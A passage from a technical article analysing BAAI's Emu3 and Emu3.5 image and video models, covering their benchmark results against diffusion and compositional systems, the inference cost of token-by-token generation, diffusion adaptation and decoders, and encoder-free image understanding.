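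This result is plausible, and it supports BAAI's claim about SDXL better than GenEval does. But the study can't show much about small differences between models. If 100 prompts split evenly between two models in a simple vote, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, so Emu3 could differ noticeably from DALL-E 3 even if their scores were level. BAAI doesn't explain in the preprint how it weighted the two ratings, how often the voters agreed, or whether they knew which model made each picture. BAAI also chose the prompts used to compare its own model with the others.

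Small human evaluations were normal in the field. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reviewed 37 papers from the main computer vision conferences and found that 17 had no human evaluation. Many of the others used fewer than 100 samples per model.

Artificial Analysis has a much larger sample for judging what the claim means, although Emu3 isn't on its leaderboard. It converts votes into Elo scores, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. In the September 2026 ranking, DALL-E 3 had 776 points from over 11,000 votes and SDXL had 677. So if Emu3 really was as good as DALL-E 3, people would have preferred its pictures to SDXL's roughly two times out of three. By 2026 that was no longer a high standard. DALL-E 3 ranked 146th and would win about 8% of comparisons with the leader, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, which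 had 1,195 points.

### Video: a lot of motion, but often the wrong action

For video, BAAI used VBench, which scores generated clips on 16 aspects, using different software for each, and combines the scores into a total. For "dynamic degree", an optical-flow network estimates how much the picture moves, and the score is the percentage of clips with substantial motion. For "human action", a recognition network checks whether the person in the clip is doing what the prompt described.

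BAAI compared Emu3 with 13 models, all of them based on diffusion. The table shows Emu3 and four of these.

| Model | Total | Dynamic degree | Human action | Spatial relationship | Scene | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-3 | 82.32 | 60.14 | 96.4 | 65.09 | 54.57 | 97.10 |
| Kling (July 2024) | 81.85 | 46.94 | 93.4 | 73.03 | 50.86 | 98.33 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 81.61 | 70.97 | 99.4 | 66.35 | 53.20 | 96.23 |
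| **Emu3** | **80.96** | **79.27** | **77.71** | **68.73** | **37.11** | **95.32** |
| OpenSora 1.2 | 79.76 | 42.39 | 91.2 | 68.56 | 42.44 | 96.75 |

Emu3's total put it fifth of the 14, behind two commercial systems, Kling and Gen-3, and two open-source models, CogVideoX-5B and T2V-Turbo. The preprint says that Emu3 falls short of Kling and Gen-3, and correctly claims that it outperforms most open-source video models. Some press coverage has claimed that Emu3 beat Kling and Gen-3, which contradicts BAAI's own table.

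Emu3 had the highest dynamic degree of all 14 models, which matters because a video model can score well on smoothness and consistency by hardly moving anything. Runway's Gen-2 had the best motion smoothness in the table, at 99.58, but a dynamic degree of only 18.89. BAAI had removed nearly still clips from Emu3's training data, which probably helped it avoid making nearly still videos.

Emu3's human-action score, however, was the lowest in the table by more than 8 points. People in its clips moved, but they were recognisably doing what the prompt asked less often than people in other models' clips. The training captions may be partly responsible, since BAAI's video captioner could miss brief movements such as a clap. Emu3 also does worse with short prompts, and most of VBench's are short. The preprint doesn't say whether BAAI rewrote them.

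This weakness barely affects Emu3's total score. VBench weights visual quality four times as heavily as agreement with the prompt, and human action is one of nine measures of agreement, so it makes up about 2% of the total. If Emu3 had matched the other models' average of 93, its total would have risen by only about a third of a point. The weakness would matter much more to someone who wanted a video of a particular action than it does in the ranking.

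The preprint gives no VBench scores for Emu3's raw output, so how much the stabiliser and the enlarging network contributed is unknown.

Diffusion-type video models soon moved further ahead of Emu3. *Goku* (2025) reports a VBench total of 84.85 for a model trained with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. That score topped the leaderboard in January 2025, four months after Emu3's preprint, and its lead over Emu3 was larger than Emu3's lead over most of the open models it had beaten.

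### Emu3.5 against Gemini 2.5 Flash Image

BAAI's successor model, Emu3.5, closed most of the gap with diffusion models in still images. It scored 0.86 on GenEval and 88.26 on DPG-Bench, up from Emu3's 0.66 and 80.60. The improvement shows that next-token prediction can produce much better images than Emu3 did. But Emu3.5 has four times as many parameters and had far more training, so the scores don't show which of the changes mattered.

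By this time GenEval was nearly useless for comparing good models. Kamath and colleagues found that Qwen-Image, an Alibaba diffusion model, scored 87.2% on GenEval with rewritten prompts, while people judged 94.8% of the same images correct. GenEval's object detector had learned from older photographs, in which a dining table usually has chairs or people around it, and it could fail to recognise a table without them. *EPIC* (2026) found the same problem with a newer generator. GPT-5.5 checked 227 images that GenEval's software had marked wrong and judged that 190 (84%) met the requirements. Emu3.5's score of 0.86 may have been close to the highest this test could measure.

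Cui and colleagues therefore also used harder tests, and compared Emu3.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a Google model from August 2025 also known as Nano Banana. The table also includes Qwen-Image, or its editing version Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 in the last four rows, because both are known to use diffusion.

| Test | What it measures | Emu3.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
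| OneIG, English | Mix of five abilities | 0.564 | 0.550 | 0.539 |
| LongText, English | Long passages of text in the picture | 0.976 | 0.869 | 0.943 |
| LongText, Chinese | The same in Chinese | 0.928 | 0.326 | 0.946 |
| CVTG-2K | Words correct across several pieces of text | 0.912 | 0.736 | 0.829 |
| ImgEdit | Editing a picture as instructed | 4.41 | 4.28 | 4.35 |
| GEdit, English | The same, with other tasks | 7.59 | 7.10 | 7.54 |
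| OmniContext | New pictures of given people or objects | 8.82 | 7.84 | 7.69 |
| ICE-Bench | 31 creation and editing tasks | 0.637 | 0.631 | 0.616 |

Emu3.5 is most impressive at rendering text inside images, which it does more accurately than Gemini in English and especially in Chinese. Its tokenizer damages small letters, but a prompt that asks for a poster usually leaves room for large ones.

However, after supervised fine-tuning, BAAI trained Emu3.5 with reinforcement learning, which favoured generated pictures that scored well with a set of automatic graders. Some graders used character recognition to check the words in a picture. Others rated appearance and agreement with the prompt, partly with image-reading models. The benchmarks use similar software, so Emu3.5 had been trained on something very like these tests. Its correctly spelled posters are still correct, but its more general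 scores may overstate how much people would like the pictures. The training may also have made its pictures less varied. On OneIG's English prompts, Emu3.5's diversity score was 0.151, tied with GPT Image 1 for the lowest in the table, which means it tends to produce much the same picture each time it is given the same prompt.

Emu3.5's advantage on the editing benchmark GEdit comes from following instructions, where it scored 8.11 against Gemini's 7.41. Gemini scored higher on visual quality, with 7.96 against 7.70. Gemini also did better on the ICE-Bench tasks that involve faces, scoring 0.617 against 0.573 for generating a picture from a reference face and 0.595 against 0.528 for swapping faces. Emu3.5's tokenizer preserves faces poorly, which would explain this. OpenAI models graded ImgEdit, GEdit and OmniContext, and differences as small as 4.41 against 4.35 on ImgEdit might disappear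 with another grader.

### Independent evidence from 2026

Neither Emu3 nor Emu3.5 is on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, so there is no large independent vote on BAAI's models. If Emu3.5 is about as good as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, as BAAI claims, it would have ranked around 54th in September 2026. Other autoregressive models are on the leaderboard, and their ranks vary widely.

ByteDance's Infinity 8B generates a coarse version of the whole image first and then predicts finer ones. It had 874 points, ahead of the diffusion model FLUX.1-dev at 841 and close to Qwen-Image at 888. DeepSeek's Janus-Pro, which predicts image tokens one at a time as Emu3 does, had 532, fewer than Stable Diffusion 2.1. Janus-Pro's low resolution of 384 × 384 pixels surely hurt it. Going by the votes, people would choose Infinity's picture over Janus-Pro's nearly nine times out of ten. Yet in Cui and colleagues'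 results for TIIF, an automated test of following instructions, Janus-Pro scored 66.5 on short prompts and Infinity only 62.1. This disagreement is a good reason to be careful with Emu3.5's automated scores, including its 89.5 on the same test.

The leaderboard doesn't list architectures, so it can't show which method is best among the top models. Cui and colleagues put GPT Image 1 among the diffusion models, but OpenAI has described the GPT-4o image generator behind it as autoregressive. GPT Image 1 had 1,010 points, more than Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. By then, good images clearly didn't require a pure diffusion model, but that isn't evidence for Emu3's method of predicting a grid of tokens row by row. *NextFlow* (2026), which like Infinity works from coarse to fine, reports matching the best diffusion models in visual fidelity. It also describes the tokenizer as the fundamental limit on the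 quality of autoregressive images.

Finished models differ in data, size and tuning all at once, so a controlled experiment would be more informative than ranking them. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) came closest to this in *Beyond Language Modeling*, training a series of models from scratch on text and images with the amount of computing held fixed within each comparison. When they replaced the compressed image grid from FLUX.1 with features from the vision encoder SigLIP 2, scores on both GenEval and DPG-Bench went up. All their models generated images by diffusion, so the study can't rank diffusion against next-token prediction, but it shows that the way a system represents images can change its scores while the training method stays the same. Emu3 differs from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 in both image representation and training method, so BAAI's comparisons can't show how much each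 contributed to the difference in scores.

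## The time cost of token-by-token generation and the return of diffusion

Emu3 draws a 720 × 720 picture in 8,193 steps, one per token, and no step can begin until the previous one has finished. Guidance doubles the number of predictions to 16,386. A diffusion model typically needs a few dozen steps. Cui and colleagues report that Emu3 took 260 seconds per picture with ordinary software and 68 seconds with FlagScale, BAAI's optimised software.

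### Why the number of steps matters

Most of this time goes into reading the transformer's parameters from memory. The chip has to read nearly all of them again for each token, which is about 15.5 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, reads about 3.35 TB per second, so this takes 4.6 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token would take about 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's top speed. *Locality-aware Parallel Decoding for Efficient Autoregressive Image Generation* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of generation "memory-bound".

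Extra tokens therefore add little time if the chip can process them in the same step. *ScanAR*, a 2026 Xiaomi paper by Qu, Chen and colleagues, measured this on the image version of Emu3.5. A step took about 61 milliseconds with one token and about 74 milliseconds with 32 tokens, which is only about a fifth longer.

Guidance adds little time for the same reason, if the software makes both predictions together. *FlashAR* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Emu3.5 took 189 seconds to generate a 512 × 512 picture when the two predictions ran one after the other, and 104 seconds when they ran together. BAAI's example script for *Emu3* runs them separately.

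The number of steps doesn't settle the total cost, however, because a diffusion step does far more work. Suppose a diffusion model had as many parameters as Emu3, worked on a grid of 8,100 positions, and used guidance for 50 steps. Here is a rough estimate for one picture on an H100, leaving out attention and assuming that each method makes its two guidance predictions together:

| | Emu3 | Diffusion model of the same size |
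|---|---|---|
| Sequential steps | 8,193 | 50 |
| Positions processed | 16,386 | 810,000 |
| Time to read the parameters | 38 s | 0.2 s |
| Time for the arithmetic | 0.3 s | 13 s |

The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the total time. The diffusion model does 49 times as much arithmetic and still finishes in a third of the time. Real diffusion models are often smaller than this and work on coarser grids, which makes them faster still.

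Diffusion models that start from masked tokens and fill them in waste some of that extra arithmetic, because they process redundant masked tokens again at every step. *Sparse-LaViDa* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) speeds these models up by leaving out the masked tokens they don't need.

The comparison also changes when a service has many users. A chip that generates 64 pictures at once reads the parameters once per step for all of them, so the slowest part of Emu3's work takes only a small fraction of the time per picture, while a diffusion model still has to do all its arithmetic for each one. Every user still waits through 8,193 steps, though, and the chip needs enough memory for all 64 pictures.

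### The key-value cache

Most of that memory goes to the key-value cache, which holds the attention keys and values of all earlier tokens. Since Emu3 never changes a token after sampling it, and no token attends to later ones, the software can compute these keys and values once and store them. Without a cache, it would process the whole sequence again at every step, which for a 720 × 720 picture means about 34 million token computations instead of 8,193.

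The size of the cache follows from the dimensions in the *Emu3* preprint. Each of the 32 layers stores a key and a value for 8 heads, with 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number:

$$32\times2\times8\times128\times2\ \text{bytes}=131{,}072\ \text{bytes}=128\ \text{KiB per token}$$

A vision token carries only 15 bits of information, but its cache entry is about 70,000 times as large.

The cache for one picture takes 1.1 GB, and guidance doubles that, because the same vision tokens have different keys and values after each prompt. Generating 64 pictures at once would take 137 GB, more than an 80 GB H100 can hold.

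A five-second video at 512 × 512 has 124,830 tokens, so its cache grows to 16.4 GB, or 32.7 GB with guidance. That still fits on one chip with the parameters, but the chip has to read both at each step, an average of about 32 GB per token. At the H100's reading speed, generating the video would take about 20 minutes, even if nothing else slowed it down. Several chips could share the work, but an interactive product would still need some way to produce many tokens per step.

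### How Discrete Diffusion Adaptation works

Emu3.5 represents images with fewer tokens than Emu3, but its transformer is four times as large, which cancelled the time saved. With ordinary software, it took 512 seconds to generate a 1024 × 1024 image of 4,096 tokens. That is 125 milliseconds per token, compared with 32 for Emu3, roughly as expected when each token requires reading four times as many parameters.

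BAAI's answer was Discrete Diffusion Adaptation (DiDA), a short round of extra training that teaches the finished model to draw by diffusion. Ordinary diffusion adds a little random noise to each number in a grid. A token is an index, and index 501 needn't resemble index 500, so discrete diffusion adds noise by replacing tokens, for example with others drawn at random from the codebook. The model then learns to recover the originals. In its simplest form, the penalty is

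$$L=-\sum_i\ln p(x_i\mid\tilde x,c)$$

where $x_i$ is the true token at position $i$, $\tilde x$ is the whole noisy grid, and $c$ is everything that came before the image. In next-token prediction, the model has only the true tokens before position $i$ to go on. Here it has the entire grid, but some of the tokens are wrong.

To generate an image, DiDA fills all 4,096 positions with noise, then repeatedly predicts better tokens for all of them in parallel. It needs several rounds because tokens in the same round are sampled independently. If a kettle could equally well be red or grey, and the model samples two neighbouring patches of it in the same round, half the time one will be red and the other grey. In the next round, each patch's prediction can use the other's current colour, so the two patches can end up the same colour. The model can also remove a second spout that appeared in an early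 round, which plain Emu3 can't do.

This requires a different attention pattern. For example, a recipe might consist of text, a picture of chopped onions, more text and a picture of the onions frying. During training, BAAI adds a noisy copy of each picture. Tokens in the noisy copy of the frying picture attend to one another in both directions, and to the earlier text and clean picture. They mustn't attend to the clean version of their own picture, because it would give away the answer. Text and clean pictures attend only to the clean tokens before them, as usual.

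The same arrangement applies when the model writes a new recipe. It produces the text token by token, switches to parallel refinement for a picture, and then treats the finished picture as clean context for the next sentence. BAAI built a scheduler into FlagScale to manage the switching.

DiDA training used a few billion tokens, compared with 13 trillion for pre-training. Some of the data was "self-distillation" data, examples that Emu3.5 had generated itself. DiDA therefore mostly teaches the model to generate the same kinds of images faster.

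### How much faster, and at what cost in quality

| Model and method | Picture size | Ordinary software | FlagScale | GenEval | DPG-Bench | GEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3, token by token | 720 × 720 | 260 s | 68 s | 0.66 | 80.60 | – |
| Emu3.5, token by token | 1024 × 1024 | 512 s | 120 s | 0.86 | 88.26 | 7.59 |
| Emu3.5, DiDA | 1024 × 1024 | 22 s | 10 s | 0.86 | 87.46 | 7.56 |

Cui and colleagues summarise this as a speed-up of about 20 times "without sacrificing performance". The speed-up is 23 times over ordinary software, but only 12 times for anyone already using FlagScale. Quality drops by less than a point on DPG-Bench and by almost nothing on the other two tests. None of the three mainly tests long passages of text in pictures, where Emu3.5 is strongest and a few wrong tokens do the most harm.

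BAAI hasn't released its accelerated model, so nobody outside BAAI can check these results on it. On the Emu3.5 model card, Cui and colleagues warn that the released versions may take several minutes per image and ask users to "stay tuned" for DiDA weights. The card still had this notice in August 2026. The main improvement for users since launch came in November 2025, when BAAI released code for vLLM, a fast inference library, that makes generation four to five times faster without DiDA.

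Zhou and colleagues tried to reproduce diffusion adaptation, but their version lowered Emu3.5's GenEval score at 512 × 512 from 80.5 to 74.2. They argue that a diffusion objective disturbs what the model learned from next-token prediction and often damages fine structure. But they trained on only 80 million tokens, while BAAI used a few billion, so the drop is probably better evidence of how much training the conversion needs than of the quality of BAAI's version.

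### Faster generation without diffusion

*FlashAR* keeps next-token prediction but changes which tokens count as "next". Zhou and colleagues added a second output branch that predicts the token below the current one, while the original branch predicts the token to the right. A learned gate combines the two predictions. The model can then fill the token grid one diagonal at a time, which takes 63 steps for a 32 × 32 grid instead of 1,024. Generating an image took 8 seconds instead of 104, and the GenEval score barely changed, at 80.2.

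Qu and colleagues do without the extra branch. Their model draws the first row token by token and then produces each later row in one step, predicting every token from the one directly above it. This cut the time for a 512 × 512 picture from 64.6 to 4.7 seconds, a speed-up of 13.8 times. The GenEval score rose to 82.4, but the ordinary token-by-token model scored 82.0 after fine-tuning on the same data, so the improvement came from the data. Drawing whole rows at once did not lower the overall score, though it did worse on prompts for two objects, with 87.9 against 92.2, and better on counting.

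At 1024 × 1024, the row method would need 128 steps instead of 4,096, a 32-fold reduction. That is twice the reduction at 512 × 512, so the method might match DiDA's speed-up on large pictures. Its performance on video is less certain. Qu and colleagues tried it on a 34-billion-parameter Xiaomi model and found a slightly lower overall score, 68.4 against 69.3, and less motion. The two versions had also received different training, so the row method may not be the cause.

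Other methods need no extra training. *ZipAR* (2024) starts a new row as soon as the row above is a few tokens ahead, and reports up to 91% fewer passes through the network on Emu3-Gen. Too short a lead harms image quality. When Qu and colleagues tested ZipAR on a much smaller image model, a lead of eight tokens gave an FID of 3.7, about the same as ordinary generation, but a lead of two gave 33.9. *Parallel Jacobi Decoding for Fast Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) guesses many tokens at once, revises the guesses in parallel, and accepts them as they settle. It reports speed-ups of 4.8 to 6.4 times with no loss of quality.

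So the long wait comes from sampling one token at a time, and diffusion is only one of several ways to stop doing that.

### Diffusion decoders for images and video

BAAI also brought diffusion back in the last step, where tokens become pixels. Emu3.5's ordinary decoder works like Emu3's and produces the picture in one pass. Cui and colleagues added an optional diffusion decoder, which starts from noise, uses the same tokens as a guide, and produces a picture with twice the width and height. They started its training from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which belongs to the model family that Emu3 was meant to replace.

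This decoder originally needed 50 denoising steps. BAAI cut them to 4 by distillation, training a faster version to reach the same result in fewer, larger steps. It did this with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. Decoding became about ten times faster, and BAAI reports no loss of quality.

On TokBench, the test of rebuilt text and faces, the diffusion decoder got 51% of text right, compared with 42% for the ordinary decoder. On small text, accuracy rose from 13% to 19%. Both decoders receive the same tokens, so the extra accuracy must come from what the diffusion decoder has learned about how letters usually look. If the tokens preserve most of an "R", it can fill in the rest.

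That doesn't work for a stranger's face, because knowing what faces generally look like isn't enough to reconstruct one particular person's features. BAAI says the decoder improves faces too, but the similarity score stayed at 0.22. The faces may well look sharper without looking more like the right people. Two general measures of reconstruction got slightly worse, with FID rising from 0.42 to 0.49 and LPIPS from 0.08 to 0.10.

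Emu3's transformer predicts the tokens for an entire clip, but Emu3.5's can generate just a few keyframes, while a diffusion-based video decoder fills in the frames between them. BAAI built this decoder from Wan2.2, a 5-billion-parameter video model from Alibaba. It receives the keyframes' tokens, a mask that marks which frames they belong to, and optionally text describing what happens in between. BAAI trained it first on one-second clips and then on clips of two to five seconds, so that it could handle different gaps between keyframes.

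This greatly reduces the number of steps. With one keyframe at each end of a five-second clip at 512 × 512, the transformer would generate 2,048 vision tokens, while Emu3 needs 122,880. The transformer's keyframes determine what happens, but the diffusion model has to generate most of the movement. If the first keyframe shows a kettle on the stove and the second shows it pouring tea, the diffusion model has to generate the kettle's movement from one place to the other.

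### Is diffusion unnecessary after all?

The preprint of *Emu3* describes next-token prediction as "eliminating the need for diffusion", and BAAI hasn't withdrawn that claim. Cui and colleagues present DiDA as a way to speed up a model that learned by next-token prediction, and take the successful conversion as a sign of how flexible such models are. A Securities Times report, *从“预测下一个词”到“预测下一个物理状态”* by Guo Bohao (2026), still describes Emu3.5 as having a purely autoregressive framework.

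The claim holds up well for still images. Emu3.5 learned to generate them through next-token prediction, followed by reinforcement learning, and its token-by-token version scores at least as well as the DiDA version on all three tests. If speed is the only objection, *FlashAR* and *ScanAR* offer ways to address it without diffusion. The claim is much weaker for video, because BAAI itself chose a pretrained diffusion model to produce the frames between keyframes. "Purely autoregressive" fairly describes how the main transformer learned, but not the complete system with its optional decoders.

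*FUDOKI*, by Wang, Lai and colleagues, argues that autoregressive models have inherent limits beyond slow generation, because top left to bottom right is an arbitrary order for drawing a picture and because attending only to earlier tokens restricts reasoning. Its model uses a discrete flow method, related to DiDA's, both to interpret images and to generate them.

DiDA didn't improve Emu3.5's scores, even though it lets every part of a picture influence every other part. This might suggest that the order matters less than Wang and colleagues believe, but DiDA was trained partly on pictures that the token-by-token model had generated, so it had little chance of outperforming that model. A fairer test of the argument about order would train two models of the same size on the same data from the start, one with each method.

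## Understanding images without a separate vision encoder

BAAI wanted Emu3 to replace both diffusion generators and compositional systems such as LLaVA, which use a pretrained vision encoder to process images. It fine-tuned a version of Emu3, called Emu3-Chat, to understand images without such an encoder.

### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose a user gives Emu3-Chat a 640 × 480 photograph of a kitchen and asks, "What colour is the kettle?" The vision tokenizer turns the photograph into an 80 × 60 grid of 4,800 vision tokens. Only the tokenizer's encoder runs, because the image doesn't need to be reconstructed. The code then puts these tokens before the question, and the transformer looks up each token's learned vector.

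These first vectors don't encode that a patch belongs to a kettle. If a patch of red enamel becomes token 17,000, it gets the same vector as every other patch with that number, including patches of fire engines and toy cars. In LLaVA, the vector that reaches the language model has passed through CLIP's layers, where each patch can use information from the rest of the picture, so it may already reflect that the enamel belongs to a kettle.

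Emu3-Chat has no separate vision encoder, so the transformer's 32 layers have to interpret the image. In a photograph of an enamel kettle, attention combines the enamel with the patches around it, layer by layer, and the same layers process the words of the question. Because no token can attend to later ones, a patch at the top of the kettle gets no information from the spout below it. Only the tokens after the photograph, which include the question, can draw on all of it. In CLIP's image encoder, by contrast, each patch can attend to every other.

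At the end of the question, the transformer scores every token in its vocabulary, and "red" should score highest. The example script in the *Emu3* code repository takes the highest-scoring token at each step, without guidance, and allows an answer of up to 320 tokens. Answering a question about an image is much quicker than generating an image, because all 4,800 vision tokens are known in advance and the transformer can process them in parallel. It then needs only one step per token of the answer.

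So no single part of Emu3-Chat corresponds to CLIP. The tokenizer compresses the picture, and the transformer recognises what is in it. The sample answers in *Emu3* show that this can work. The model names the Brooklyn Bridge, transcribes a formula into LaTeX, and works out from a diagram of a food chain that fewer phytoplankton would mean fewer fish. But BAAI chose these examples, so they don't show how often the model answers such questions correctly.

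### Two rounds of fine-tuning

The first round of training combined image-understanding data with plain text. BAAI resized each image to about 512 × 512 pixels and counted only the penalties for text tokens, whereas the quality fine-tuning for Emu3-Gen counted only those for vision tokens. If each vision token had kept its pre-training weight of 0.5, a short answer of 20 tokens about the kitchen photograph would have had less than 1% of the total weight.

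The second round, instruction tuning, taught the model to answer users' questions instead of just describing the picture. BAAI trained it on a subset of the questions and answers assembled for LLaVA-OneVision, a later compositional system in the LLaVA family. It enlarged images below 512 × 512, shrank those above 1024 × 1024, and kept the original size of the rest. A scanned page at 1024 × 1024 becomes 16,384 tokens, four times as many as at 512 × 512, so each letter is spread over four times as many patches. The preprint doesn't give the number of examples in either round.

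### Two models from one base

Emu3-Chat and Emu3-Gen share a vision tokenizer and all of their pre-training, but they are separate models with about 8.5 billion parameters each. Someone who wants to generate an image and then ask questions about it needs both, which in practice isn't much simpler than running a diffusion model alongside LLaVA.

Emu3's image-generation and image-understanding models are unified only in that they share a base, which is useful because one long round of training served both purposes. But the generation and understanding scores in *Emu3* come from different models, and BAAI gives no understanding scores for the shared base. The preprint therefore doesn't show that one set of parameters could do both jobs at the reported level. It also doesn't compare Emu3-Chat with a similar model that was never trained to predict vision tokens, so we don't know whether learning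 to generate images helped or hurt its ability to understand them.

Emu3.5 comes closer to being one model for both reading and generating images. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned it on all its tasks together, expecting the tasks to help one another. The data came to about 150 billion tokens and included 3.7 million examples of questions about images, again from LLaVA-OneVision's data. But they then applied reinforcement learning aimed mainly at generation, and they report no standard test of reading images, so it's unclear how well Emu3.5 does this.

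### Twelve tests against LLaVA-1.6

BAAI's main claim about understanding images is that Emu3 has a higher average score across twelve tests than LLaVA-1.6-7B, a compositional system released in January 2024. The table lists the tests by the size of Emu3's lead. A dagger marks tests for which both models trained on images from the related training set. OCRBench is scored out of 1,000, so the table shows its results of 687 and 532 as 68.7 and 53.2.

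| Test | What it covers | Emu3-Chat | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench | Reading text in images | 68.7 | 53.2 | +15.5 |
| ChartQA † | Charts | 68.6 | 54.8 | +13.8 |
| SEED-Bench | General multiple-choice questions | 68.2 | 64.7 | +3.5 |
| AI2D † | School science diagrams | 70.0 | 66.6 | +3.4 |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 64.7 | 64.9 | −0.2 |
| RealWorldQA | Everyday scenes | 57.4 | 57.8 | −0.4 |
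| POPE | Whether an object is present | 85.2 | 86.5 | −1.3 |
| MMMU | University-level problems | 31.6 | 35.1 | −3.5 |
| GQA † | Objects and their relations | 60.3 | 64.2 | −3.9 |
| MM-Vet | Questions that combine several skills | 37.2 | 43.9 | −6.7 |
| VQAv2 † | Short questions about photographs | 75.1 | 81.8 | −6.7 |
| MMBench | General multiple-choice questions | 58.5 | 67.4 | −8.9 |
| **Average** | | **62.1** | **61.7** | **+0.4** |

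Emu3 scores higher than LLaVA-1.6 on four tests and lower on eight, and its lead in the average comes from OCRBench and ChartQA. Without those two, LLaVA-1.6 would average 63.3 and Emu3 60.8. The abstract of *Emu3* describes this as "surpassing" LLaVA-1.6, while the introduction more accurately describes the two as competing.

A different choice of tests could also have favoured Emu3. BAAI's results include three more tests, and Emu3 beats LLaVA-1.6 on all of them: ScienceQA, DocVQA and InfoVQA. Including these would bring the averages to 63.7 for Emu3 and 61.5 for LLaVA-1.6. Most of the change comes from ScienceQA, where Emu3 scored 89.2 and LLaVA-1.6 scored 70.2, but only Emu3 had trained on images from that test's training set.

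Such training is common and doesn't mean the model has seen the test questions, but it does make a score less informative about unfamiliar kinds of pictures. On the eight tests in the table without a dagger, Emu3 averages 58.9 and LLaVA-1.6 averages 59.2. The two models are about level, which is still a respectable result for Emu3, since it has no pretrained vision encoder or pretrained language model.

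Emu3 also did better than most earlier encoder-free models. EVE-7B, which feeds image patches directly into a pretrained language model, scored lower than Emu3 on SEED-Bench (56.8) and MMBench (52.3) but higher on VQAv2 and GQA.

### Newer readers

LLaVA-1.6 was no longer the best model of its size when the preprint came out. LLaVA-OneVision had appeared a month earlier, but BAAI left it out of the comparison, even though it had reused that system's questions. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?*, list the published scores of a LLaVA-OneVision version built on the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2. It scored 48.8 on MMMU, 80.0 on ChartQA and 87.5 on DocVQA, compared with Emu3's 31.6, 68.6 and 76.3. So a compositional system trained partly on the same questions was already well ahead, even on charts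 and documents, where Emu3 is strongest.

The gap has since grown. Zou and colleagues compared Emu3-Chat with Qwen3-VL-8B, a compositional system that Alibaba described in November 2025, and with their own October 2026 model, which reads images as discrete tokens.

| Test | Emu3-Chat | Qwen3-VL-8B | Zou and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 31.6 | 69.6 | 64.3 |
| MMStar, general questions | 46.5 | 70.9 | 68.5 |
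| OCRBench, out of 1,000 | 687 | 896 | 867 |
| DocVQA, scanned documents | 76.3 | 96.1 | 95.4 |
| InfoVQA, infographics | 42.7 | 83.1 | 77.7 |
| CharXiv, reasoning about scientific charts | 14.1 | 46.4 | 49.3 |

MMMU is mostly multiple choice, and guessing alone would score over 20, so Emu3's 31.6 is a weak result. Zou and colleagues tested Emu3 on InfoVQA themselves and got 42.7, close to the 43.8 that BAAI reported, which is some reassurance about BAAI's figures. All these models have about 8 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference. It could come from the data, the language model or the way the system represents images, and critics of Emu3's design have concentrated on the last.

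### Do tokens made for rebuilding pixels carry meaning?

The objection to Emu3's design is that a tokenizer trained to reproduce images will be bad for answering questions about them. BAAI trained Emu3's tokenizer for reproduction, which did not push it to give two kettles similar tokens unless they looked alike. A red kettle may share more tokens with a red car than with a steel kettle. Answering questions requires a representation in which kettles resemble one another and their exact color hardly matters.

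*TokenFlow* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a ByteDance paper, compared three kinds of image encoder in LLaVA-1.5: CLIP, which produces continuous vectors; several tokenizers trained to reconstruct pixels; and VQKD, a discrete tokenizer trained to reproduce CLIP's features.

| Source of the image representation | Form | Trained for | SEED-Bench | MME perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Continuous | Matching images to text | 64.1 | 1,461 |
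| VQKD | Discrete | Reproducing CLIP's features | 57.8 | 1,252 |
| LFQ | Discrete | Rebuilding pixels | 41.1 | 890 |
| VQGAN | Discrete | Rebuilding pixels | 38.2 | 756 |

Replacing CLIP with discrete tokens of similar content lowered the SEED-Bench score by about 6 points. Replacing those with pixel-trained tokens lowered it by another 17 to 20, to not far above the 25 expected from guessing. When Qu and colleagues grouped images by their tokens, the groups from VQGAN, an ancestor of Emu3's tokenizer, shared colours, while those from VQKD shared a subject. But images rebuilt from VQKD's tokens were badly blurred.

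Their remedy, TokenFlow, keeps two codebooks with a shared numbering, one for meaning and one for appearance. Each patch gets the number that minimises a weighted sum of both distances:

$$k=\arg\min_i\left(d_{\text{sem},i}+w\,d_{\text{pix},i}\right)$$

In TokenFlow, a red kettle and a steel kettle can have different tokens whose entries in the meaning codebook are close. With the language model Vicuna-13B, its largest version averaged 64.0 on eleven tests, compared with 62.9 for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 60.9 for Emu3. TokenFlow had more training data than LLaVA-1.5, so the tokenizer may not account for all of its lead. Emu3 scored below even the older LLaVA-1.5 on this set of tests, which leaves out OCRBench and ChartQA. TokenFlow isn't encoder-free, since half of it starts out as a pretrained vision encoder.

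*AToken*, by Lu, Song and colleagues at Apple, trained one network to both rebuild and recognize images. They started from SigLIP2, a vision encoder similar to CLIP, and trained it to support rebuilding images while a penalty kept its judgments of which texts fit an image close to the original's. The resulting model correctly classified 82.2% of ImageNet photographs without training on the categories, compared with 83.4% for SigLIP2. This drop of about one point suggests that the two goals conflict much less than the VQGAN results imply.

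AToken is weaker evidence about discrete tokens, though. Its discrete version has nearly the same recognition score, but Lu and colleagues compute that score from continuous features, before the step that turns them into tokens. They also used the continuous version when they connected AToken to a language model, where it replaced another vision encoder, Oryx-ViT. It did better than Oryx-ViT on four of seven image tests and worse on MMMU, MathVista and OCRBench. In the text, they claim an improvement on all seven, which their table contradicts.

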